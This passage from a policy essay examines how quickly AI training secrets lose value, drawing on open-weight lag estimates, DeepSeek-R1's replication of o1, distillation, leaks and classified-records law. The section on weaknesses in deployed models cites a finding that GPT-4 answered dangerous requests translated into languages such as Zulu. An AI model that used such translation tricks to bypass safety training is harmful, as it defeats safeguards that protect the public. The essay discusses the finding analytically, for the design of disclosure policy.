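| MIRI | 60× | 2 months |

Several estimates cluster near the low end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running models, as opposed to training them, improves about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both papers by Ho and colleagues and the review come largely from Epoch AI. The review's author also concedes that one of his earlier growth rates could be up to nine times too high, because it assumed that all laboratories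 had equally good methods at any given date.

The estimates also leave out much of the improvement in post-training, the work done on a model after the main training run, which has produced many recent advances. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. General progress would take about 25 months to match that at threefold growth a year, and about 15 months at sixfold growth. Rivals had reasoning models within months, so in this case the secret lost value far more through rediscovery than through supersession.

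### Why an overtaken method can still be useful

A training secret doesn't necessarily lose half its value every eight months just because the computing power needed halves every eight months, even though the decay example above happens to use the same number.

Suppose a developer has a secret method that doubles its efficiency, in a field where public methods triple efficiency every year. At the start, its rival has an efficiency of 1 and the developer has 2. A year later, public methods have raised the rival to 3 and the developer to 6. If the developer then reveals the secret, the rival also rises to 6. The year-old method still doubles the rival's efficiency, even though the rival passed the developer's starting efficiency months earlier.

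As long as gains multiply in this way and the rival doesn't discover the method independently, the developer's lead stays at about 7.6 months. Faster public progress would make the lead shorter, 4.6 months at sixfold growth, but the lead still wouldn't shrink over time.

In practice, gains overlap to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by adding a set of improvements to an LSTM, the type of language model that was standard before the transformer. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold increase. If the overlap were spread evenly, a method that doubles efficiency by itself would increase it about 1.6-fold in combination with the others. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figure may not hold for large ones. Still, the result suggests that an older method usually keeps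 part of its usefulness when combined with newer ones.

Disclosure under an agreement would also cover all the methods used in a training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the individual changes they tested improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, so few would be worth stealing separately, but together they could be. Ten methods that each improve efficiency by a factor of 1.2 would together improve it by a factor of 6.2, or about 3.4 after the same allowance for overlap. A developer that judged its secrets one by one might conclude that each had become trivial and then hand over a sizeable advantage.

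Some methods even gain value over time, because they work better on larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's reading of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A rival that acquires many more chips during the disclosure lag could get more from such a method at the end of the lag than at the beginning.

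This also casts doubt on what the growth rates measure. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that two changes, the move to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent progress could come from a few old methods whose benefit grows as developers use more computing power, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. In one of their examples, the efficiency of modern models grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an ordinary transformer. A developer could not use a high growth rate of that kind to predict how soon a new method will replace its own.

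Their extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computing power, which Epoch AI considers a serious weakness. It also thinks better data explains a large part of the gains, perhaps most. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate cannot separate better data from better use of the same data, so it does not give separate rates at which datasets and architectures lose value, although a disclosure agreement might well treat the two differently.

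Larger scale can also make a method obsolete. Ho and colleagues mention that particular settings and ways of splitting text into units may stop helping as models grow. A developer would then lose little by revealing them, even if nobody else had rediscovered them.

Disclosing an old secret is therefore harmless only if the rival already has it, or has a substitute good enough that the secret would add nothing. The secret's age does not show whether either is true. To find out, the inspected party would have to know its rival's methods, which the rival is equally keen to hide. It could instead wait until each method is published, but then the delay would vary from one detail to the next, and the verifier could not know in advance when the records would open.

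### The holder's loss and the recipient's gain

The holder's loss from disclosing a secret differs from the recipient's gain, especially when the recipient is far behind. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and lacks a method that makes computing power go twice as far. The rival is in effect twenty times behind, and learning the method would bring it to ten times behind. That would be a real gain for the rival but would barely affect the leader. Epoch AI, in its essay on laboratories with little computing power, doubts that copying innovations could make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

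*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), provides some evidence for this asymmetry. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on one test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, computing power explained 80 to 90% of performance. Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others, and among the major developers the computing power needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50. If this pattern holds, a leader with plenty of computing power could reveal its methods to a laggard with little risk to its lead, and the laggard would get much closer to abilities that the leader acquired long ago.

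Someone who read the training records would not gain all of that 61-fold difference, since it also reflects datasets, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers. The analysis assumes that each company's advantage was constant throughout the period, so it cannot show how quickly any advantage faded.

An old method may also stay useful for longer to a recipient with few chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for training runs of 10^18 operations, which are tiny by current standards, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8. Almost all of that gain came from the transformer, without which the doubling time would be vastly longer. If general progress does little for small developers, it is slow to replace what a disclosed method could give them. MIRI's estimate suggests the opposite, since it implies that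 the cost of matching a capability level someone else has already reached halves every two months. The first calculation is for a fixed amount of computing power and the second is for a fixed level of capability, and neither settles how long an old method would remain useful to a particular laggard.

Whether the recipient's gain matters depends on what the holder wants to protect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. More actors can reach a given level of performance, and every actor can reach a higher level with the same investment. The leader reaches a new capability first and has moved further ahead by the time a smaller actor follows. A company that competes for customers may be content with that. A government that fears a dangerous use of the capability may not be, because smaller actors who acquire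 it still have it however far ahead the leader moves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two reasons not to dismiss a weak recipient. A recipient without the chips, data and engineers to apply a training recipe could still sell it or pass it on to someone who has them. And know-how helps to build every later model, while a stolen model doesn't improve. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary that had obtained this technique before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on. A developer may therefore have stopped worrying about a method because its own products no longer rely on it, while its government still has good reason to keep that method from a particular recipient, and the two would then want different disclosure lags for the same record.

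## How quickly rivals have caught up with frontier methods

Nobody can directly measure how long training secrets last, because developers do not announce the ones they still hold. Researchers instead measure how long rivals take to match a model's abilities. Most of their evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, selling access without releasing the weights. The strongest open-weight developers are mostly Chinese companies with far fewer chips than these three. Their lag shows how fast a capable follower catches up, though the leaders' nearest rivals may be quicker.

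### The lag in ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. It repeated the analysis in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months since that January. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. The average gap in score was about 7 points in the earlier period and 8 in the later one, roughly the difference between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

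For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day being assessed. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

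The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), which was then eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. The central estimates therefore put Kimi between five and eight months behind, but the margins of error overlap so much that the generous test could put it closer.

Epoch AI thinks its average probably understates the true lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

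Followers have taken longer to match closed models at hacking, an ability that worries governments. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

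The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI about hacking, but finds the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on a private programming test that CAISI built, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

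| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
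| AISI | Hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends as much on the test as on the model, and a negotiator who quotes "three months" is using the most favourable figure available. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and about eight months behind on CAISI's general measure. In the simulated network, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been the best at the time of its release.

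The leading companies are much closer to one another. Between early February and mid-April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model that scores between 155 and 157 in Epoch AI's table, a spread smaller than the margin of error on any one of the scores. A company worried mainly about those two or three competitors therefore has hardly any capability that they lack. The scores don't show whether the three companies used the same methods.

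### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of rivals reproducing a secret method. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own in November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

OpenAI said at launch that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not disclose the learning algorithm, the source of the rewards, the training problems or the amount of computing power. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

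DeepSeek had to work out the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started from DeepSeek's existing language model, V3, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program scored them, mainly for correctness. Training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The team gave this first version no worked examples of reasoning, but its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. For R1, the team added a few thousand worked examples, to make the reasoning readable, and several further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as the full version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

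DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of possible steps, but both approaches failed. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI's o1 relied on something similar. One line from OpenAI's training records about what had worked might have spared DeepSeek these attempts, and a disclosure agreement would reveal many such lines.

DeepSeek found a method that gives similar results to OpenAI's, but it may or may not be the same method. DeepSeek had developed its own learning algorithm and published it in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train and o1 perhaps ten times as many, but this is little help in determining whether the training methods differ. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little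 computation, in which case most of the difference would come from the underlying language models.

DeepSeek certainly learned from OpenAI that the idea worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory shows that something is possible, others will put effort into it. Several did so within months, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

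DeepSeek may also have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this. DeepSeek later told the *Nature* reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that V3's training data came from the web and so included text written by other companies' models. Outsiders can't check either company's claim. But copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning and the central stage of DeepSeek's training needed only problems and a program to mark the answers. Other groups could repeat that stage using DeepSeek's paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models", but they don't say whose models, and DeepSeek also distils its own.

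R1 replicated o1 four months after o1's release, but OpenAI had been keeping the work secret for longer than that. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the project behind o1 existed by November 2023 at the latest, under the name Q*. OpenAI therefore kept it secret for at least 10 months before release, and R1 appeared 14 months after November 2023. If a treaty counted its disclosure lag from the end of a training run, some of the months before release would count towards the lag. With a six-month lag, OpenAI could have had to explain its reasoning models to a rival before it had sold any.

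R1 was also a quick case. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Followers can copy a cheap idea much sooner than they can pay for a large training run. A good deal of GPT-4's performance came from its size, and few open-weight developers could afford a model that big in 2023.

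### Distillation, hiring and theft

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, for instance to make a small version that is cheap to run, but doing it with a competitor's model is disputed. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, reviews the reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published in the preceding months. In the most detailed of these, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

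Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but says public information does not show how much this helps them. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow so closely, because Chinese researchers are themselves innovative and have other ways to get American secrets. The companies making the accusations are losing sales to cheap Chinese models, which is a reason for some caution about the scale they report.

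Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much distillation helps followers. MiniMax allegedly held at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If these averaged 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each, MiniMax would have collected about 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into a set of smaller models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME maths exam, against R1's 79.8%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses from several such cases that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold on a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold.

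Distillation mostly transfers a model's abilities, not the know-how used to build it. A company that distills Claude gets a model that answers somewhat as Claude does, but it does not learn how Anthropic cleaned its data, which experiments failed or in what order the training stages came. Buck notes that open-weight developers probably distilled a good deal, so the gap in ability understates how far behind their methods are. A company that caught up in four months by distilling might still gain a lot from its rival's training records a year later, because it would need those methods to build a model better than the one it distilled.

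Know-how spreads when researchers change employers or spies break in. Toner observes that an algorithmic secret often fits into a few sentences, or even one, and frequently moves between companies and countries when someone who knows it changes jobs. In 2023 an intruder accessed OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding of taking large amounts of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Leaks like these strengthen the case for delayed disclosure, since revealing a secret to a recipient who has already stolen it gives away nothing new. However, the victim may not know what the thief took.

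### What the laboratories' own behaviour suggests

A laboratory knows better than outsiders how useful its methods still are, so its publishing decisions are some evidence of how quickly it thinks they lose value. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The policy makes sense only if the company believes that such work is worth protecting at first and that, at least for the papers concerned, it can accept the loss of secrecy after six months.

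DeepMind's six-month embargo is still a poor guide to how long a treaty should delay disclosure. The embargo covers only papers that the company is willing to publish eventually, and one researcher could not imagine it releasing the transformer paper today. It also begins when a paper is ready, which may be long after the discovery. Finally, a paper explains an idea but usually omits much of the data and many of the settings, all of which an audit of a training run would examine.

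OpenAI went further with GPT-4, releasing a technical report in March 2023 that gave no details of the model's size, architecture, data, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. That July, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 "experts", with each token passing through two of them. It also reported that OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, using some 25,000 chips over roughly three months. OpenAI did not confirm the account.

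If the account was right, the main architectural secret of the best model in the world leaked about four months after release, and nearly a year after OpenAI finished the main training run. But the leak didn't enable anyone to build GPT-4 that summer. Google had published the idea of dividing a model into experts years earlier, and competitors learned only that OpenAI had found it worth using at that scale. They still had to collect the data, buy the chips and make the design work, and the first open model to match GPT-4 came about a year after the leak. A developer might therefore lose little by revealing an architecture fairly early, provided that it keeps the data and the detailed recipe secret.

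In his essay, Buck asks how many months into the future he would have to see to be as well informed as if he worked at a frontier company. His answer is about 2.5 months, close to the median answer from the company staff he asked. He thinks architecture and algorithms have historically been the least important part of what insiders know.

Buck is estimating how much companies' secrets would help him make AI safer, not how quickly rivals catch up, so his estimate gives less support for a very short lag than it seems to. Knowing the exact settings of a training run wouldn't help him much with safety, but a competitor might pay a lot for them. He is also unusually well connected and hears rumours from several companies, and his estimate assumes a job that would show him only one company's secrets, perhaps not all of them. One of his reasons for doubting that the companies have much "secret sauce"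 is that open-weight models are not far behind. His estimate is therefore partly based on the evidence on open-weight lag and cannot confirm it.

He does give a useful example of a secret that was less exclusive than it seemed. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it, so each company could have kept guarding it from the other two without gaining anything. A developer can also make the opposite mistake and think rivals know a secret when they don't. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already had its reasoning method, even while being secretive about it.

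### Mansfield's survey of other industries

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, a classic study of how long industrial secrets last, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. He found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally reached them within about a year.

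His results lend some support to delayed disclosure. They suggest that in most industries secrets leak through departing staff, suppliers, customers and talk among engineers, and that firms keep innovating anyway. Secrets can leak from AI companies in the same ways, and AI researchers change jobs often and mostly live in one part of California. But if a detail takes 12 months to leak and a model stays at the frontier for only four or five months, the developer may get all the benefit it wanted from the secret before rivals learn it.

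Still, I would not apply his figures to training details. Mansfield asked firms when their rivals learned things, and firms can report only the leaks they know about. He also found that processes tended to leak more slowly than products, which makes sense, since a competitor can buy a product and take it apart. Training details are closer to a process, because customers see the finished model's answers but learn little from them about how the developer mixed the data.

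### From matched abilities to aged secrets

A leader's methods can stay useful to rivals for very different lengths of time, even when the lag in ability is always four months. Suppose two followers both match a leader's model after four months, and so look the same on Epoch AI's index. One has worked out the leader's method, so seeing the training records at month 12 gives it no advantage. The other has distilled the leader's model and rented more chips, and still needs twice as much computing power as the leader for the same result. The records could halve its computing costs from then on.

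The lag in ability can also overstate how long a secret lasts. A follower may know exactly how the leader trained its model and remain months behind because it lacks the chips. Even a follower that learned everything on release day would need time for its own training run. The lag is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how long a secret lasts, and it should not be used as a half-life in a decay formula.

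The protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 allows a cleaner comparison, because its maker later published the method. DeepMind demonstrated the program at a competition in late 2020 but described its architecture only in outline. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months, without knowing the specific architecture or the details of the training. DeepMind published those details the day RoseTTAFold came out. On the competition's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% by one measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. So capable outsiders got most of the way in seven months from an outline, but the details would still have helped them. I find this more informative than any of the benchmark lags, though it is one case in a small field, and the follower was a university group with modest computing power and no product to sell.

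The largest gap in the evidence concerns secrets that rivals have not matched, because researchers can measure a lag only after a follower has caught up. Suppose a laboratory has 20 valuable secrets, and rivals match 12 of them after four months on average while the other eight are still safe after two years. A researcher who studied only the matched secrets would find an average lag of four months. A disclosure delay of 12 months would then seem more than long enough, but it would reveal all eight secrets that the laboratory had most reason to keep. Medical trials have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end, and statisticians handle it by including the survivors in the analysis. That is impossible here, because only the laboratory knows how many secrets it has, and it may not know which ones its rivals lack.

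Measures of ability have a milder version of the problem. Epoch AI measures how old the closed models are that today's open models can match, which does not show how long the current leaders will stay ahead. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI says the 4-to-7-month lag does not predict whether open models will repeat them. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

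The lag may also change, even if the secrets are no better or worse, if companies change how soon they release models. From 2023 to 2026 the leading companies mostly released new models soon after finishing them, because they were competing for customers, and every release gave followers something to study and distil. Buck expects that to continue for now. But a company whose AI systems were speeding up its own research might get far ahead of its rivals and feel less need to release anything. Those rivals would then have no outputs to train on and no demonstration that a new idea works. The 2026 figures would then be of little use for setting a disclosure lag, and governments would badly want to know what the company was doing.

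## Which details stay sensitive, commercially and militarily

How long a training detail stays valuable depends largely on the kind of detail. Rivals will probably soon learn an idea that fits into one sentence and visibly changes how the finished model behaves, but they may never learn the thousands of small decisions about which web pages to discard.

### Technical know-how

Architecture probably loses its value fastest. Many engineers have to know it to run the model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer part of it from test results and from the speed of a model's answers. Developers of open-weight models also have to reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the weights without it.

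Post-training methods spread quickly too, because they are cheap to try and often change behaviour that customers can see. Because they are cheap, a small team, or even one person, could also use one to make a freely available model more capable without paying for a full training run. A government may therefore want to keep such a method secret for longer than its developer does.

The training recipe is harder to learn from a departing employee, because the code for a complete training process can run to tens of thousands of lines, far more than one person could remember. But settings that suit one model often need changing for a larger one, so an old recipe becomes less useful as models grow.

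Efficiency methods range from a single setting, such as storing numbers with fewer digits, to large engineering systems. Some suit only one generation of chips, so a developer no longer needs them after replacing those chips.

Data seems to keep its commercial value longer than ideas do, because a rival can rediscover an idea but has to collect or buy data. Buck notes that open-weight developers give away their models but still hide their data mixtures. According to Toner, a developer accumulates trillions of words of text, examples that people wrote for particular tasks, and ratings that compare one answer with another. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American laboratories. Toner thinks much of the stolen data could probably be used to train advanced models, and whoever has a copy can reuse it for each new model.

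### Failed experiments

A rival with a record of failed experiments can skip ideas that didn't work. Suppose ten ideas seem equally promising and only one works. A rival that tests them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average to find it. If the rival already knows which eight of the ten failed, it will need only 1.5.

These tests can cost more than the run that produces the finished model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the language model on which it built R1, but that figure excludes all earlier research and trials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware also served other projects, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the cost of V3's experiments, but the final run was clearly a small part of the company's costs.

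Under American law, an AI company's trade secrets may include "knowledge of what does not work" (Hattingh, 2025, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*). Failed experiments are not visible in the finished product, so rivals usually learn of them only from an insider or by repeating them.

Still, failures become less informative over time. A rival may already have run the same tests, and an idea that failed on a small model may work on a larger one. An old list of failures could even discourage a rival from trying a good idea. DeepSeek published two of its failed approaches to reasoning in its R1 paper, so at least some failures are not worth hiding once the developer has found something that works.

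### Data that brings legal trouble

A developer may have to keep its data secret long after the data has stopped being useful for training. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites in 2021 and 2022. The legal risk had long outlasted any advantage the books gave its early models.

Delaying disclosure doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of a copyright suit. American copyright owners have three years to sue, and many courts count from the day the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. If the owner first learns of the copying from the disclosed records, the three years may start only then. A developer would therefore want the verifier not to tell courts or copyright owners what it read, or an audit that didn't reveal a list of sources.

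Developers may train on conversations with their users, and someone who told a chatbot about an illness in 2024 may still want to keep it private in 2044. A publisher may also license its archive for training but forbid the developer to share the text, and an agreement between governments wouldn't automatically override that licence.

### Weaknesses in a model still in service

Training records can also help an attacker misuse a model. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 often answered dangerous requests translated into languages such as Zulu. They had to discover this by trying different languages, but a list of the languages in OpenAI's safety training would have shown an attacker which ones to try first.

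Training details that reveal a model's weakness stay sensitive for as long as people use the model. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in August 2022 and offered the model in ChatGPT until April 2025. A 12-month disclosure lag would have opened the records in August 2023, about 20 months before that use ended. The parties could agree to withhold such details until the developer retires the model, but a newer model trained on the same safety data might have the same weakness.

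### Weights

Anyone who obtains an old model's weights can still run it. The owner loses less money from a theft once better models are free to download, and a stolen copy of the original GPT-4 would now be worth very little. But an old model keeps its dangerous abilities. Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model which stood out for its hacking skill in the British government's tests, will be as good at finding software flaws in 2030 as it was in 2026. Defenders will have fixed many of the flaws it could find by then, though some organisations run old software for years.

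The US government has also treated weights as sensitive. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it first put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded that rule but kept the legal power behind it. A letter to Anthropic later required a licence before any transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person.

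Delayed disclosure doesn't include weights, but a carelessly worded treaty could release them. Developers save copies of the unfinished weights during a run so that they can restart after a fault. If the treaty required "all training records", the verifier would receive these copies, and the last of them would be nearly as capable as the finished model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

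The time scales below are rough judgements, not measurements. They count from the end of training and assume a capable rival.

| Detail | What makes it lose value | What keeps it sensitive | Plausible time scale | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Leaks, clues from the running model, open-weight releases | An unusual design that rivals haven't tried | 3 to 12 months | Moderate, from a few known cases |
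| Training recipe | Larger models need new settings | Rivals cannot easily reconstruct the whole process | 1 to 2 years | Weak |
| Efficiency methods | Better methods and new chips | Rivals that are short of chips or use old ones | 6 months to 2 years, longer during a chip shortage | Moderate for average progress, weak for single methods |
| Data sources and mixtures | Better data | Cost of collection, lawsuits, privacy, licences | 1 to 3 years commercially, decades for personal information | Weak commercially, stronger on legal risk |
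| Post-training methods | Visible results and cheap imitation | Small groups can apply them to free models | 3 to 12 months | Moderate, mainly from reasoning models |
| Failed experiments | Rivals run the same tests, or larger models change the result | Outsiders cannot see them | 1 to 3 years | Very weak |
| Weaknesses in a deployed model | The developer fixes the flaw or retires the model | Newer models may share the flaw | Often 2 years or more | Moderate |
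| Weights | Free models become as good | Dangerous abilities remain | About a year commercially, no clear limit for dangerous abilities | Moderate commercially, weak on long-term danger |

### What a state stands to lose

A company can stop caring about a secret once the model built with it has earned back its cost, but a state still has to consider whether disclosure would improve a rival's position relative to its own, even if its companies would lose no sales.

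Efficiency methods matter most here, because they can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner guesses that these controls make computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. If so, methods that made training three times as efficient would offset that increase.

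Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give DeepSeek as an example. Public reports suggest that its models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of better methods. The budget comparison is doubtful, because the reported figure of $5.6 million left out many costs. But DeepSeek trained on H800s, Nvidia chips that exchange data more slowly to comply with export rules, so it had good reason to find ways around that limitation.

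An American developer might undervalue its old methods. Suppose it buys new chips and abandons the software it wrote for the previous generation. The software has no commercial value to the developer, but it could be what a Chinese laboratory needs if export controls have limited that laboratory to the older chips. The software would remain sensitive for as long as the laboratory couldn't get enough newer chips.

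Chinese laboratories may not need much help, though. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that export controls pushed them to develop their own efficient methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the computing power needed to develop each innovation in a catalogue, and counts how many could have been found under various limits on computing power. It concludes that countries under American export controls probably have enough hardware to keep discovering new methods at about the current rate. The catalogue can include only innovations that outsiders know about, so it provides little evidence about secrets that companies have kept.

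Publishing efficiency methods could also weaken the agreement that disclosure is supposed to support. Many proposed rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power. As *The Closing Window* (2026) explains, better methods let developers build dangerous models below that limit, and eventually on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer chip were enough to build such a model, controls based on computing power would probably stop working. A verifier that wants the limit to hold therefore has its own reason to prefer that developers disclose these methods privately rather than publish them.

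Classified data may stay sensitive much longer than any training method. Suppose a navy trains a model on recordings of a rival's submarines. The list of recordings would show what the navy can hear and suggest where its sensors are, and that could matter for decades. If a model was trained on reports from informants, disclosing the data could put them in danger. Records of how armed forces used a model might reveal their targets or plans. The realistic choices for such material are to audit it without revealing its contents or to exempt it from disclosure, but an exemption would give cheats a way to hide a forbidden training run.

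### Nuclear secrets and other classified records

American law has two very different rules for how government secrets expire, and most classified records fall under one of them, Executive Order 13526. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, agencies must automatically declassify records of lasting historical value after 25 years. An agency can ask a panel to exempt information whose release would still do harm, but it must define the information narrowly and set a date for its release. Information about human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for up to 75 years. The Obama White House said the order established for the first time that no records may stay classified indefinitely.

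Nuclear weapons information falls under the Atomic Energy Act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), "Restricted Data", which includes how to design and make nuclear weapons, never becomes public automatically, so an official has to decide to release it. The Energy Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, but officials presume that detailed weapon designs are secret, "whether in the active stockpile or retired". An unauthorised leak doesn't automatically end the secrecy. The department can also classify information that a private company produced without a government contract.

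Keeping old designs secret makes sense for nuclear bombs. The United States has built better bombs since 1945 and has no use for its designs from that year, but a country without nuclear weapons could still build a terrible weapon from one.

Like ordinary classified records, most training details become less sensitive as circumstances change, but they do so in much less than 25 years. Weights with dangerous abilities and data that would help someone make a biological weapon are closer to bomb designs, which stay sensitive.

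It is harder to say how long training recipes for dangerous models stay sensitive. A recipe is useless without chips, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, so more groups could use the recipe each year. It could therefore become more dangerous with age, at least until a better recipe was public. Bomb designs are different because they require plutonium or enriched uranium, which remain hard to make.

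The nuclear rules also allow officials to classify a collection of facts that are individually harmless. A complete training record might deserve the same caution, since dozens of minor improvements can add up to a large advantage. But the rules forbid using classification to hide violations of the law or to restrain competition. An AI agreement would need a similar limit, because developers will be tempted to call a commercial secret a matter of national security.

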